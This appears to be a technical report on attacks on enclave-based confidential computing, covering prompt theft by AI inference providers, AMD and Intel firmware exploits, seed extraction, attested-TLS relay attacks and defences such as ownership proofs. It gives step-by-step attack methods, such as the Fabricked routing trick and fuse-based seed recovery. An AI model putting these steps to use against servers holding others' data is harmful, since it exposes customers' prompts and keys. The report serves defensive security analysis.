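Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers could read and keep prompts without a break-in, using a marketplace's ordinary logging functions. Prompts sent to American providers reached Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Hackaday adds that the Chinese lab MiniMax opened the secret links in more than half the prompts sent to its models. MiniMax said that an automated security system had opened them and that the company had turned the function off.

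The method is good at proving a leak occurred, because nobody could have guessed the secrets. It probably misses many leaks, since a thief who stores prompts without trying the keys or links goes undetected. It also can't show how a thief got in, so the providers have to explain the cause.

### What caused the leaks

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many AI providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that OpenRouter removed three providers after the study and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (individual model services), some as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three providers.

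Other accounts disagree about which providers they were. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* lists Together AI, Phala and Novita. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. The providers' own explanations are more useful than either list. The table also includes NEAR AI, another company that sells AI services running in enclaves, which reported a separate break-in that month.

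| Provider | Reported cause | Part played by enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a password-like credential, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July | None reported |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November | None reported |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter | The server was running in a mode that bypassed the protection |
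| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited flaws in the software that serves AI models | The flawed software was inside the enclave |

None of these explanations involves an interposer, a forged attestation or a broken processor. The providers wrote them and have an interest in looking good, but they admitted to embarrassing faults such as a routing error or a missing safeguard, which is some reason to believe them. The explanations can't rule out a physical attack that nobody has noticed.

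Phala's case is the most relevant because the company runs only enclave-based AI services. Its attacker had access on 21 and 22 October and possibly until 8 November, according to ENTER.CO. These dates fit the largest theft in the Dragos study, though Dragos hasn't named the provider. Miller reports that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave, and that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic.

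Miller argues that a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft. That is probably right about this attack, but customers had bought the service partly to avoid having to trust Phala to set it up properly. A customer who required a valid attestation before sending each prompt might have been safe, while those who came through OpenRouter relied on others to check it.

Phala had suffered another breach in June. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says a flaw in its management interface let an attacker alter customers' confidential virtual machines. The attacker added a script that ran at startup and may have read secrets after the machine decrypted them. The attack lasted about a day, and Phala learned of it from a customer before its own monitoring detected it.

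Within nine months of telling customers that their workloads were safe from physical attack, Phala lost control of some of those workloads through a web interface. Its earlier claim may still have been true, but guards and cameras don't protect against faulty software.

NEAR AI (2026) reports that an intruder ran code inside one of its servers, even though the enclave was on, by exploiting SGLang, a widely used program for serving AI models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another system.

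According to Miller, the attack used a function in SGLang that updates a model's weights and can turn incoming data into running code. SGLang's designers therefore meant the function to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. The only remaining protection was a separate program that screened incoming requests, and a second flaw let the attacker's request through.

The hardware kept the host out of the enclave and correctly reported which software was running, as its makers promise, but the approved software was vulnerable. The configuration was public, and volunteer reviewers from the company teemoon had noted in August that the functions needed no password. They missed the two flaws that made this exploitable.

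Miller observes that enclave-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic but are overrepresented among the providers it removed. Three removals are weak evidence that such providers are less secure than others. Outsiders may also inspect them more closely, because their code and attestations are open.

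## Attacks on the same enclaves without physical access

Guards and locked racks can keep out someone with an interposer, and Asad and colleagues consider them the host's responsibility. But these measures don't stop attacks that need no physical access. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke AMD's enclaves using only the control that an operator has over a server's software and firmware. Under AMD's threat model, SEV-SNP should withstand a dishonest operator with that control.

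| Attack | Assumption that failed | What the attacker gains | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | The hypervisor cannot write to the ownership table during setup | Access to virtual machines' memory, and forged attestations | Firmware |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | A setting changed on one half of a processor core cannot disturb a program on the other half | Keys, and control of the operating system inside a virtual machine | Microcode |
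| Fabricked (April 2026) | The Secure Processor's writes reach memory | Access to virtual machines' memory, and forged attestations | Firmware |
| Milan seed extraction (2026) | Software cannot learn the chip's root secret | Forged attestations for any firmware version | AMD saw no need for action |
| Mior (November 2026) | The Secure Processor reads and writes real memory | Access to virtual machines' memory, and forged attestations | Firmware, with part of it due in December 2026 |

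### Fabricked

An AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric. Routing rules send each read or write to memory or to a device such as a graphics card, depending on its address. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used false rules to stop AMD's ownership table from being set up properly.

When the server starts, the AMD Secure Processor sets the rules for memory, and the motherboard's firmware sets the rules for devices. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, because a cloud provider can supply its own. The firmware is therefore supposed to finish by having the Secure Processor lock the rules. Schlüter and colleagues modified the firmware to skip this step, and the Secure Processor did not check whether the rules were locked.

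Device rules shouldn't affect the ownership table, which is in memory. But the researchers found that when the Secure Processor makes a request, the network looks at the device rules first. The attack works as follows:

1. The hypervisor writes entries of its own choice in the memory where the ownership table will be.
2. It adds a device rule that covers the same addresses.
3. The Secure Processor writes the proper starting entries, but the network sends them elsewhere.
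4. The Secure Processor reports that SEV-SNP is ready.
5. The hypervisor removes the false rule, and the processor starts enforcing the hypervisor's table.

The table includes the entries that protect the table itself, so the hypervisor can now change any part of it.

Schlüter and colleagues used this to turn on debug mode in a customer's virtual machine after attestation. Each attempt to overwrite the encrypted setting had a 50% chance of success, as in DDRop, and the virtual machine cannot detect failed attempts. The attack took about 1.6 milliseconds on average over 1,006 runs. The researchers also replaced a modified virtual machine's measurement with that of a genuine one, which worked every time.

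The researchers tested the attack on their own server, not a rented one, because faulty firmware could have ruined the provider's machine. This is a small limitation, since a provider can install whatever firmware it likes on its own servers.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity (5.9 out of 10) and attributes it to the missing check on the lock. Firmware can add that check. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether the order in which the network applies its rules is also a mistake, or whether changing it would require new hardware.

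Their results provide little evidence about Intel. TDX also treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted, but Intel's checks on that firmware are proprietary and undocumented, so the researchers could not study them. They chose AMD partly because it publishes much more of its code. In an earlier review of TDX, Google found no weakness to malicious firmware, but it also complained about the lack of documentation.

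### Two more attacks on the ownership table

The ownership table can't protect itself until it exists, so during setup AMD uses a temporary barrier that blocks the hypervisor's writes at the memory controller. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes how a hypervisor can get around the barrier by leaving a write waiting in the processor's cache, then releasing it after the Secure Processor finishes the table and lifts the barrier. Changing 8 bytes in the entry that protects the table itself is enough to compromise the whole table. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had released fixes.

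Mior is closer to Fabricked, but the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it. According to *Mior* (2026), the attacker sends both the Secure Processor's writes and its reads to a device the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the Secure Processor reads back the values it has written, and the card's own memory can return them. The check then succeeds while part of the real table remains uninitialised.

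Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. The researchers tested only one Zen 5 processor but consider the two previous generations potentially affected. AMD lists one firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send another to server makers in December.

### StackWarp

StackWarp interferes with a running program and doesn't need the ownership table. Many server processors can run two programs at once on the same core, so an operator can run its own code beside a customer's virtual machine.

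A program uses an area of memory called the stack to store working values and the addresses in its code that it must return to. The stack pointer marks the program's current place in the stack, and AMD processors have a circuit called the stack engine that speeds up changes to this pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented control bit that turns the engine on or off. The processor doesn't coordinate this switch properly between the two halves of a core, so an attacker on one half can flip the bit to move the stack pointer of a program on the other half by a predictable amount.

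The victim's program then uses the wrong data or jumps to the wrong place in its code. Zhang and colleagues used this to get past the password check for remote login, gain administrator rights and run code in the operating system's kernel. They also recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature.

RSA is a signature method based on a public number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. A signature s on a message m is correct if sᵉ leaves the remainder m when divided by N, where e is also public. To save time, software often calculates the signature separately for p and q and then combines the two results. If only the q part is wrong, sᵉ − m is still divisible by p but not by q, so

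p = greatest common divisor of (sᵉ − m) and N.

For example, let N = 33, e = 3 and m = 5. The correct signature is 14, because 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5. Suppose the fault produces 26 instead. Then 26³ − 5 = 17,571, whose greatest common divisor with 33 is 3. The attacker now knows that p = 3 and q = 11, and can calculate the private key.

AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Zhang also advised operators to consider temporarily running only one program per core for virtual machines with high integrity needs. This advice helps protect customers only if their operator follows it, and a dishonest operator can ignore it.

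### What firmware can fix

A dishonest operator can also leave a server unpatched. AMD defends against this by making the attestation key depend on the firmware version. An operator can use Fabricked to falsify a measurement, but an unpatched server still can't sign with the patched version's key. For each affected server family, AMD lists the firmware version that customers can check for in an attestation to confirm that Fabricked is fixed.

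Firmware can fix Fabricked because the Secure Processor could have checked the lock but didn't. DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness check, which firmware can't add. Battering RAM's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

### The root seed of Milan processors

Milan is AMD's name for its third-generation EPYC processors, the first with SEV-SNP. Each has a secret root seed in its fuses, which are tiny parts of the chip that store a permanent 1 once blown. The processor derives its attestation key from this seed by hashing it repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. In outline,

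secret for version 9 = hash(secret for version 10).

Firmware at version 10 can work out the secrets for versions 9, 8 and so on by hashing, but not the secret for version 11, because nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards. Attackers who break into old firmware can therefore sign reports only as old firmware, and a careful customer will refuse those reports.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got around this by extracting the root seed itself. They first loaded old firmware with a known flaw, which the chip allowed because the code that loads the firmware is permanent and doesn't refuse old versions. AMD had signed the encrypted form of the firmware but didn't check what it decrypted to, so they could make the Secure Processor run their own code by tampering with the decryption key.

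At that point they still had only an old version's secret. The chip stopped them from reading the root seed, but not from writing to its fuses. They could therefore find the seed one bit at a time:

1. Blow the fuse for one bit, which makes that bit a 1.
2. Restart the server and see whether the derived key has changed.
3. If it has, the bit was originally 0. If not, it was already 1.

After 256 bits, the attacker has the whole seed. Every bit is now 1, so the chip can no longer produce its original key, but the attacker can calculate that key on any computer. Shen and Qin also describe another method, in which they make the chip accept firmware they signed themselves and labelled with the highest possible version number.

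Updates don't undo the theft because they don't change the root seed. The attacker can calculate the key for each new version AMD releases, and can sign for versions that don't exist yet. The attacker can pose only as the Milan processor whose seed they stole, so a customer can avoid the risk by refusing all Milan servers. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack.

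Researchers had previously extracted these seeds by disturbing the chip's power supply, which usually meant opening the server. Shen and Qin needed only software, and they installed the old firmware through the server's remote management controller.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it is not possible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the second step depended on the first. This is not a good answer, because an operator can reinstall the old firmware. AMD's 2021 fix relied on customers recognising old firmware from its attestation, and they can't do that once an attacker has the root seed.

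### Diversion attacks on attested TLS

Even if an enclave and its attestation key are secure, the customer's data still has to reach that enclave. Most internet connections use TLS, a protocol that starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation from the enclave.

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that an attacker can make a client verify a genuine enclave and then send its data to another machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led the research. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes two forms of the attack:

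- In a relay attack, the attacker answers the client in place of the enclave. Sardar (2026) shows the attacker passing the client's random number to a genuine enclave and returning its attestation. The attestation is valid, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. The borrowed GPU report worked in much the same way.
- In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the client to a compromised machine that can also produce an acceptable attestation. The client checks which software is running but not which server it has reached, so it doesn't notice.

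Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The flaw is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Some of these attacks need more than a position on the network, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that stolen reusable credentials can make them possible.

SC Media named Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data in enclaves, and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, as affected. It included no response from either company and reported no theft of users' data. In a draft for the IETF, which develops internet standards, Sardar lists Meta's design as one that relies on the client's random number.

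Anjuna, a confidential computing vendor, responded to the wider coverage with *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, which accepts the findings but argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in making this distinction, but the distinction is sound, and it means that new software could fix the problem. One proposed fix ties the attestation to the current connection and checks the service's identity separately. According to *TEE Anchor*, which proposes proof of who owns the machine, attesting after the handshake should also prevent relay attacks.

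Guards around the genuine enclave don't help against these attacks, because the data never gets there. It may go to a machine in the attacker's home, where they have time to attach an interposer.

### Who learns of a flaw first

Even when a flaw can be fixed, customers may be exposed for months without knowing it. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first fix to server makers on 26 November, but customers had no public notice until 14 April 2026, so for more than four months they had no reason to insist on the new version. The researchers acknowledge that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that the providers can install the fix, even though under this threat model the provider may be the attacker.

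More flaws of this kind are likely. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that the Infinity Fabric has too many interdependent settings for anyone to test exhaustively. *Staleus* (2026), a related attack from the same group at ETH Zurich, needs only control of the hypervisor.

Guarding the premises keeps out interposers, but it doesn't restrict an operator who controls the server's software. The customer depends on AMD to find and fix each flaw such an operator could exploit, and on being able to check that the server has the fix.

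## Defences for existing servers

Firmware updates can fix many software flaws in enclaves, but they can't improve a server's memory encryption, because the encryption engine is a fixed circuit between the processor and its memory modules. Microcode updates change how the processor carries out instructions, but the engine encrypts every line sent to memory regardless of which instruction wrote it. Encryption with counters would also need extra circuits to fetch and check them, and on-chip storage for the most important ones. *TEE Anchor*, from the Japanese company Acompany, concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

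This leaves two kinds of defence. Operators and developers can make better use of the memory protection that servers already have, or customers can insist on servers that an attacker is unlikely to reach.

### Intel's cryptographic integrity mode

This optional mode stores a tag with each line of memory. Intel describes how the processor calculates it, which in outline is

tag = MAC(secret key, ciphertext, encrypted address, ownership bit).

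A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that nobody can compute without the key. Intel builds its MAC from SHA-3, a standard hash function. The ciphertext is an input, so changing even one bit of it almost always makes the check fail. The processor encrypts the address with a secret that differs for each virtual machine, so the check also catches a line moved to another address, or one virtual machine's data substituted for another's.

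Because the tag depends on the address, the mode also helps against aliasing. If the processor writes a line at one address and reads it back through another, the tag doesn't match.

When a check fails, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the data and marks the line as "poisoned". If the trusted TDX module reads a poisoned line, the processor shuts down the mode in which TDX runs, so an attacker can't keep guessing tags for the module's data.

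None of the inputs records when the processor wrote the line, so DDRop could still forge a launch measurement in this mode. Intel's table of physical attacks rates integrity as "no" in the default mode and "partial" in this one, noting that the gain covers attacks across different keys that don't involve replay. Both modes get "no" for replay protection and "partial" for confidentiality.

The mode protects SGX less than it protects TDX. All SGX enclaves on a server share one key, so the tag can't distinguish one enclave's data from another's at the same address.

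Intel lists the mode as available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It doesn't reduce memory capacity, because the tag goes in the spare storage that server modules have for error correction. The processor fetches the tag along with the data. But this leaves less room for error-correction codes, so the server can recover from fewer memory faults. Intel also warns in a guide to TDX performance that encryption and integrity protection can slow memory access.

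Operators who can accept lower reliability have good reason to turn the mode on even if they are not concerned about physical attacks, because it also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

### Randomising data before it reaches memory

Software can make ciphertext less revealing by changing what it writes. In AMD's example, a block with only one secret byte had 256 possible ciphertexts. If such a block has spare space, the program can put a new 8-byte random number there at every write. Each value of the secret then has 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts, and an observer will almost never see the same one twice.

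The random number has to change each time. If the program picks it once at startup, the same secret still produces the same ciphertext for the rest of the run. Intel warns that adding randomness only once makes the dictionary larger but doesn't remove it.

A block with no spare space needs another method. The program can pick a random 16-byte mask r and store two blocks:

first block = data XOR r

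second block = r.

Applying XOR with r again recovers the data. Both blocks look random and change at every write, even if the data stays the same. In the earlier example of a routine that swaps A and B only when a secret bit is 1, all the ciphertexts would now change whatever the bit was, so the observer couldn't learn it. This method doubles the memory needed for the protected data and adds the time needed to generate the random numbers.

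Randomising the data written to memory works well for a few small secrets, but developers have to find every place where a secret reaches memory, and even major encryption libraries have many. Compilers also put temporary copies of values in memory that the programmer didn't ask for. Randomising the data doesn't hide the addresses a program uses, which were enough for the Membuster attack.

Customers also can't apply the method to Intel's own enclaves, which hold the attestation keys, because only Intel can change that software. A customer could randomise every secret in their own program and still send data to a fake enclave whose attestation was signed with a stolen key.

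### Looking for an interposer at startup

Intel's startup check looks for aliases across a set of known-good memory configurations. The firmware also verifies that the memory settings are locked, so that software can't rearrange memory afterwards. But Battering RAM's interposer began creating aliases only after such checks had finished, and an interposer that only reads memory traffic doesn't create any.

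Slow memory might reveal a listening interposer like TEE.fail's, so firmware could keep enclaves disabled when memory runs unusually slowly. That would make listening harder, but it could also block enclaves on untampered servers with slower memory, and it wouldn't detect DDRop's full-speed interposer.

Opening the server's case to check for an interposer is more reliable, but the result holds only until someone next has access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker can install DDRop's interposer in minutes.

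### What freshness would cost

Only new processors can provide freshness, but research designs give some idea of the overhead. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes a way to protect 512 GB of memory against replay without a counter for every 64-byte line. The design tracks whole 4-kilobyte pages, each of which holds 64 lines.

A small region of 128 MB works as it did in early SGX, with a counter tree. Programs use pages in this region, and the rest of memory holds pages that are waiting. Whenever the processor moves a page out to the larger area, it encrypts the page with a new random key and computes an 8-byte tag. It then combines the tags of 16 pages into one tag, and 8 of those into another:

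512 GB ÷ 4 KB = 2²⁷ pages

2²⁷ ÷ (16 × 8) = 2²⁰ top-level tags

2²⁰ × 8 bytes = 8 MB.

These 8 MB fit in the small region, where the counter tree protects them. If an attacker puts back an old page with its old key and tag, the tags above it no longer match. If the attacker restores those too, the mismatch moves up to the small region, which the attacker can't roll back.

Checking all these tags before each use would be slow, so the processor gives the program its data first and checks it in the background. The program can continue after two memory reads, one for the data and one for its key. Before the program makes a request to the operating system, the processor waits for the check to finish. If a check fails, the whole system shuts down. Sunny and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a failed check means someone has tampered with the machine.

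They simulated the design on a set of standard benchmark programs and compared it with early SGX and with Penglai, an earlier research design that uses a larger tree:

| Design | Average speed, compared with unprotected memory |
|---|---|
| Early SGX | 17% |
| Penglai | 66% |
| SecScale | 76% |

At 76% of normal speed, a job takes about 1.3 times as long. Early SGX did far worse here than in Gueron's test because many of these programs did not fit inside the protected region. Bringing in a page from outside the region could take early SGX about 40,000 clock cycles. Only about 0.02% of instructions caused this delay, but they accounted for most of the lost speed.

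SecScale's tags and counter tree take up about 1.1 GB of storage and its page keys another 2 GB, for a total of 0.6% of the 512 GB.

These results suggest that freshness is possible for a large server, with a slowdown many customers would notice. They don't establish how large the slowdown would be on a real server. Sunny and colleagues simulated one processor core with two memory channels, while a real server has many cores competing for memory. The slowdown also depended heavily on how each program used memory, and they didn't test AI models or large databases.

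The design can also leak information to an attacker watching the bus. A program may briefly use false data before the check fails, and the addresses it accesses during that time appear on the bus. Sunny and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat model. As they describe the encryption, the four 16-byte blocks in a line share one key, so equal blocks in the same line would produce equal ciphertexts.

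Intel has not announced anything similar for TDX. The October 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists protected links to devices, post-quantum cryptography and better attestation among the planned additions, but not memory freshness. Intel will support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s, so owners may run machines with today's memory encryption for years.

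### Proving who holds the server

If the memory bus can't be protected, customers can at least try to choose whose building it is in. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), this matters most when a firm, such as a genomics company, an AI service or an online bank, runs its enclaves on a reputable cloud to serve its own customers. The firm knows where its servers are, but its customers can't confirm it. A dishonest firm could claim to use a large cloud provider while running the service on a machine in its office, with an interposer fitted.

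A cloud provider registered with AMD can already replace a server's usual attestation key with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a secret it keeps for that provider, and the key's certificate ties any attestation signed with it to the provider. A customer who accepts only that provider's certificates will reject a server in someone's office. But AMD designed VLEK for cloud providers, so a bank or hospital with its own servers probably can't use it.

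Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements should be open to any owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. The owner signs it, and the relying party compares the server's identifier in the endorsement with the one in Intel's certificate. The relying party can then identify the owner without trusting a claim from the server itself.

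The scheme is still new. Bronk and colleagues published its specification as a draft in July 2026, and it covers only SGX and TDX. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, the moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that owners can use to extract the identifiers an endorsement needs.

### How TEE Anchor works

*TEE Anchor* applies the same idea to Intel and AMD servers and to Arm's enclave design. It relies on the chip ID, an identifier unique to each processor. On Intel servers, the chip ID is in the certificate that Intel issues for the PCK, and on AMD servers it is in the attestation report.

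The owner registers each server once:

1. An administrator obtains the server's certificate or attestation report and checks it against the manufacturer's root certificate.
2. The administrator extracts the chip ID.
3. The owner puts the chip ID and the type of enclave in a new certificate and signs it with the owner's own key.
4. The owner publishes the certificate.

When a customer later wants to use an enclave, the customer's software does the following:

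1. It checks the attestation in the usual way, and stops if anything is wrong.
2. It extracts the chip ID from the attestation or the manufacturer's certificate.
3. It checks the owner's signature on the owner's certificate, and can also check whether the owner has revoked it.
4. It compares the two chip IDs and accepts the server only if they match.

The owner certifies the chip ID rather than the attestation key because the key changes with firmware updates, while the chip ID stays the same. If the owner certified the key, they would need to issue new certificates for every server after each update.

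### Why a key stolen from another machine fails

Suppose a hospital accepts only servers certified by a particular cloud company. The company owns server D. An attacker owns server X, keeps it at home, and has stolen its PCK with an attack like TEE.fail. The attacker can now forge attestations that pass all of Intel's checks.

The company's certificate for D is public, so the attacker can copy it and present it with a forged attestation. But Intel's certificate for the stolen key contains X's chip ID, while the company's certificate contains D's. The hospital's software detects the mismatch and rejects the attestation. The attacker can't change X to D in Intel's certificate without invalidating Intel's signature. The attacker also can't make a certificate for X in the company's name, because that requires the company's private key.

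The same check stops an attacker who uses DDRop to forge a measurement on X, because the signature, though genuine, comes from a server that the company never certified.

To pass the check, the attacker needs a key from D itself. This may still be possible in three ways:

- Someone may have stolen the key before D reached the company, while it was in transit or at a supplier. *TEE Anchor* suggests that the owner reset the platform's keys when installing an Intel server.
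- The company may sell D and forget to revoke its certificate. The buyer would then have physical access to a server that customers still trust.
- An intruder may extract a key without touching the server. Shen and Qin did this on AMD's Milan processors using only software, and D's certificate would still match the forged attestation.

Owners can revoke their own certificates, which may be much faster than waiting for Intel or AMD to act. That helps if the owner discovers the theft and is willing to admit it.

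*TEE Anchor* also argues that checking ownership reduces the risk from attacks on attested TLS, because an attacker can then divert a customer only to another of the owner's servers, not to one in the attacker's home. The argument is weaker for relay attacks, because the paper assumes that a well-designed service's private keys leak only through physical attacks and excludes bugs in the service's own software. But the intruder at NEAR AI used such a bug to run code inside an enclave, and code running there could copy a private key.

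### Using a second security chip

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a scheme proposed by Rezabek and colleagues, requires evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM). A TPM is a separate security chip that records hashes of the software a server loads at startup and signs the record with its own key. A cloud provider can also give each virtual machine a TPM implemented in software, called a virtual TPM.

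The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key, much as Intel certifies the PCK. The relying party receives a TDX quote and a TPM quote and checks that they come from the same machine. The TDX quote authenticates the key that the virtual TPM uses for signing. Several of TDX's measurements cover the same software as the TPM's record, such as the firmware and the operating system kernel, so the two should agree. Rezabek and colleagues designed these links to stop an attacker from combining valid evidence from two different machines.

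One prototype runs on TDX servers that Google rents out whole. On these servers, the TPM's record also covers the hypervisor, so a customer can learn whether someone has modified it, which a certificate with only a chip ID can't show.

DCEA doesn't yet work with AMD servers, because SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine only at launch and has no registers for software that loads later. DCEA also adds a second device that can fail, the TPM. *TEE Anchor* cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack that undermined TPM attestation without physical access.

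### Shared lists of trusted servers

A relying party can also keep a list of approved processors and refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues call this the more restrictive approach and report that several blockchain services were adopting either such lists or checks on a server's location.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, maintains a shared list that links chip IDs to physical locations. According to *TEE Anchor*, a majority of members must approve each new entry, and the evidence for it can include a visit by a member, a tamper-evident radio tag or a DCEA check. Every addition goes into a signed record from which nobody can delete entries.

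This gives customers more than the owner's word about where a server is. But a visit shows only where the server was that day, and the visitors can't see who opens the case afterwards.

### The cost of each check

*TEE Anchor* reports that its check added about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36%, to the time needed to verify a TDX quote. With SGX and a remote verification service, the check added 5.5 milliseconds, which was only 4.5% because the network connection took most of the time. Registering a server took about 6 or 7 milliseconds. For comparison, the paper cites the DCEA researchers' measurements of about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 milliseconds for one from a hardware TPM.

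The comparison is somewhat unfair because the TPM figures measure the time to produce signed evidence, while the TEE Anchor figures measure the time to check a certificate. The difference in speed also matters little to a customer who checks a server once at startup and then uses it for hours, though it could matter to a service that verifies a new enclave for every request.

The organisational work is the larger burden. Owners have to protect their signing keys, revoke certificates when they retire servers, and control who enters the building. The Alliance's members also have to gather evidence and vote.

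### Trusting the owner

All of these schemes move trust from the memory hardware to the owner's guards, staff and suppliers. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as a neutral third party, assuming that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. *TEE Anchor* likewise leaves the owner responsible for physical security and the supply chain.

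That assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company tempted to steal one customer's data for profit. It is weaker for a single technician who takes a bribe, and it doesn't cover a company acting under a court order.

A certificate also shows only that an organisation vouches for a server, not that anyone is protecting it. In the *TEE Anchor* tests, the software could read the chip IDs it needed even on machines rented in Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An organisation can therefore sign a certificate for a server it has merely rented, or for one that sits unguarded in a warehouse.

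Ownership proofs are useful when the user trusts the owner of the building but not the firm that runs the service. They don't help anyone who wants to keep data from the owner, such as an AI developer who sends encrypted weights to a customer's own data centre. The proof would correctly show that the customer owns the server, but the customer could still fit an interposer.

The table compares the defences. SecScale's entries describe what the design should do if someone built it.

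| Defence | Passive reading of the bus | Active tampering | Stolen attestation keys | Hostile owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic integrity mode | No protection | Blocks changes across different keys, but not old data | No protection | Blocks some tampering, but the owner can still listen |
| Randomising data in software | Hides the randomised values, but not addresses | No protection | No protection unless Intel changes its own enclaves | Hides the randomised values from a listening owner |
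| Checks at startup | Could catch equipment that slows memory | Catches aliases that already exist at startup | No protection | Little protection, since an interposer can wait |
| SecScale (simulated) | Hides most repetition, but not addresses | Detects altered and old data | Makes theft from memory harder, but doesn't reject a stolen key | Protects against most attacks on the memory bus |
| VLEK, Platform Ownership Endorsements and TEE Anchor | Depends on the owner's physical security | Depends on the owner's physical security | Reject keys from servers the owner hasn't certified | No protection |
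| DCEA | Depends on the provider's physical security | Depends on the provider's physical security, but can reveal a modified hypervisor on servers rented whole | Aims to reject evidence combined from different machines | No protection |
| Proof of Cloud list | Depends on security at the listed location | Depends on security at the listed location | Rejects keys from unlisted servers | Outside checks at registration, but no protection afterwards |

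## Custom hardware for confidential AI

Ownership proofs don't protect an AI developer whose model runs in a customer's own building, and the customer may not want the developer to see its prompts. Some companies and researchers therefore want hardware designed to protect both the model and the prompts.

### Why AI strains ordinary enclaves

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a guide by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It describes inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, among three parties that don't trust one another. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, and the customer wants to hide prompts and answers. The service provider wants to run the model while assuring the other two that it can't see the weights, prompts or answers.

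Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for inference at this scale. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes serving language models from standard enclaves, also describes their overhead as impractical for large models.

AI systems also spread secret data over more hardware than most programs do. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1 TB, so the operator has to divide the model among several accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do most of an AI system's arithmetic. Prompts and intermediate results travel from the host processor to the accelerators and between accelerators, and an attacker could eavesdrop on any of these links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their guide, which is a large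 gap for anyone running a model of this size.

They describe two ways of getting secret data into an accelerator that has its own enclave:

- With two enclaves, a confidential virtual machine on the host decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator.
- With one enclave, only the accelerator has the key. The host passes on ciphertext that it can't read.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode uses two enclaves, one on the host's processor and one on the GPU, so the data is exposed to every attack on the host's memory. A single enclave on the accelerator would protect much better against interposers, because nothing useful to an attacker would cross the host's memory bus. But the accelerator would then have to handle all of the prompt processing, including the work that host software does now.

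### Using enclaves to check the machine's owner

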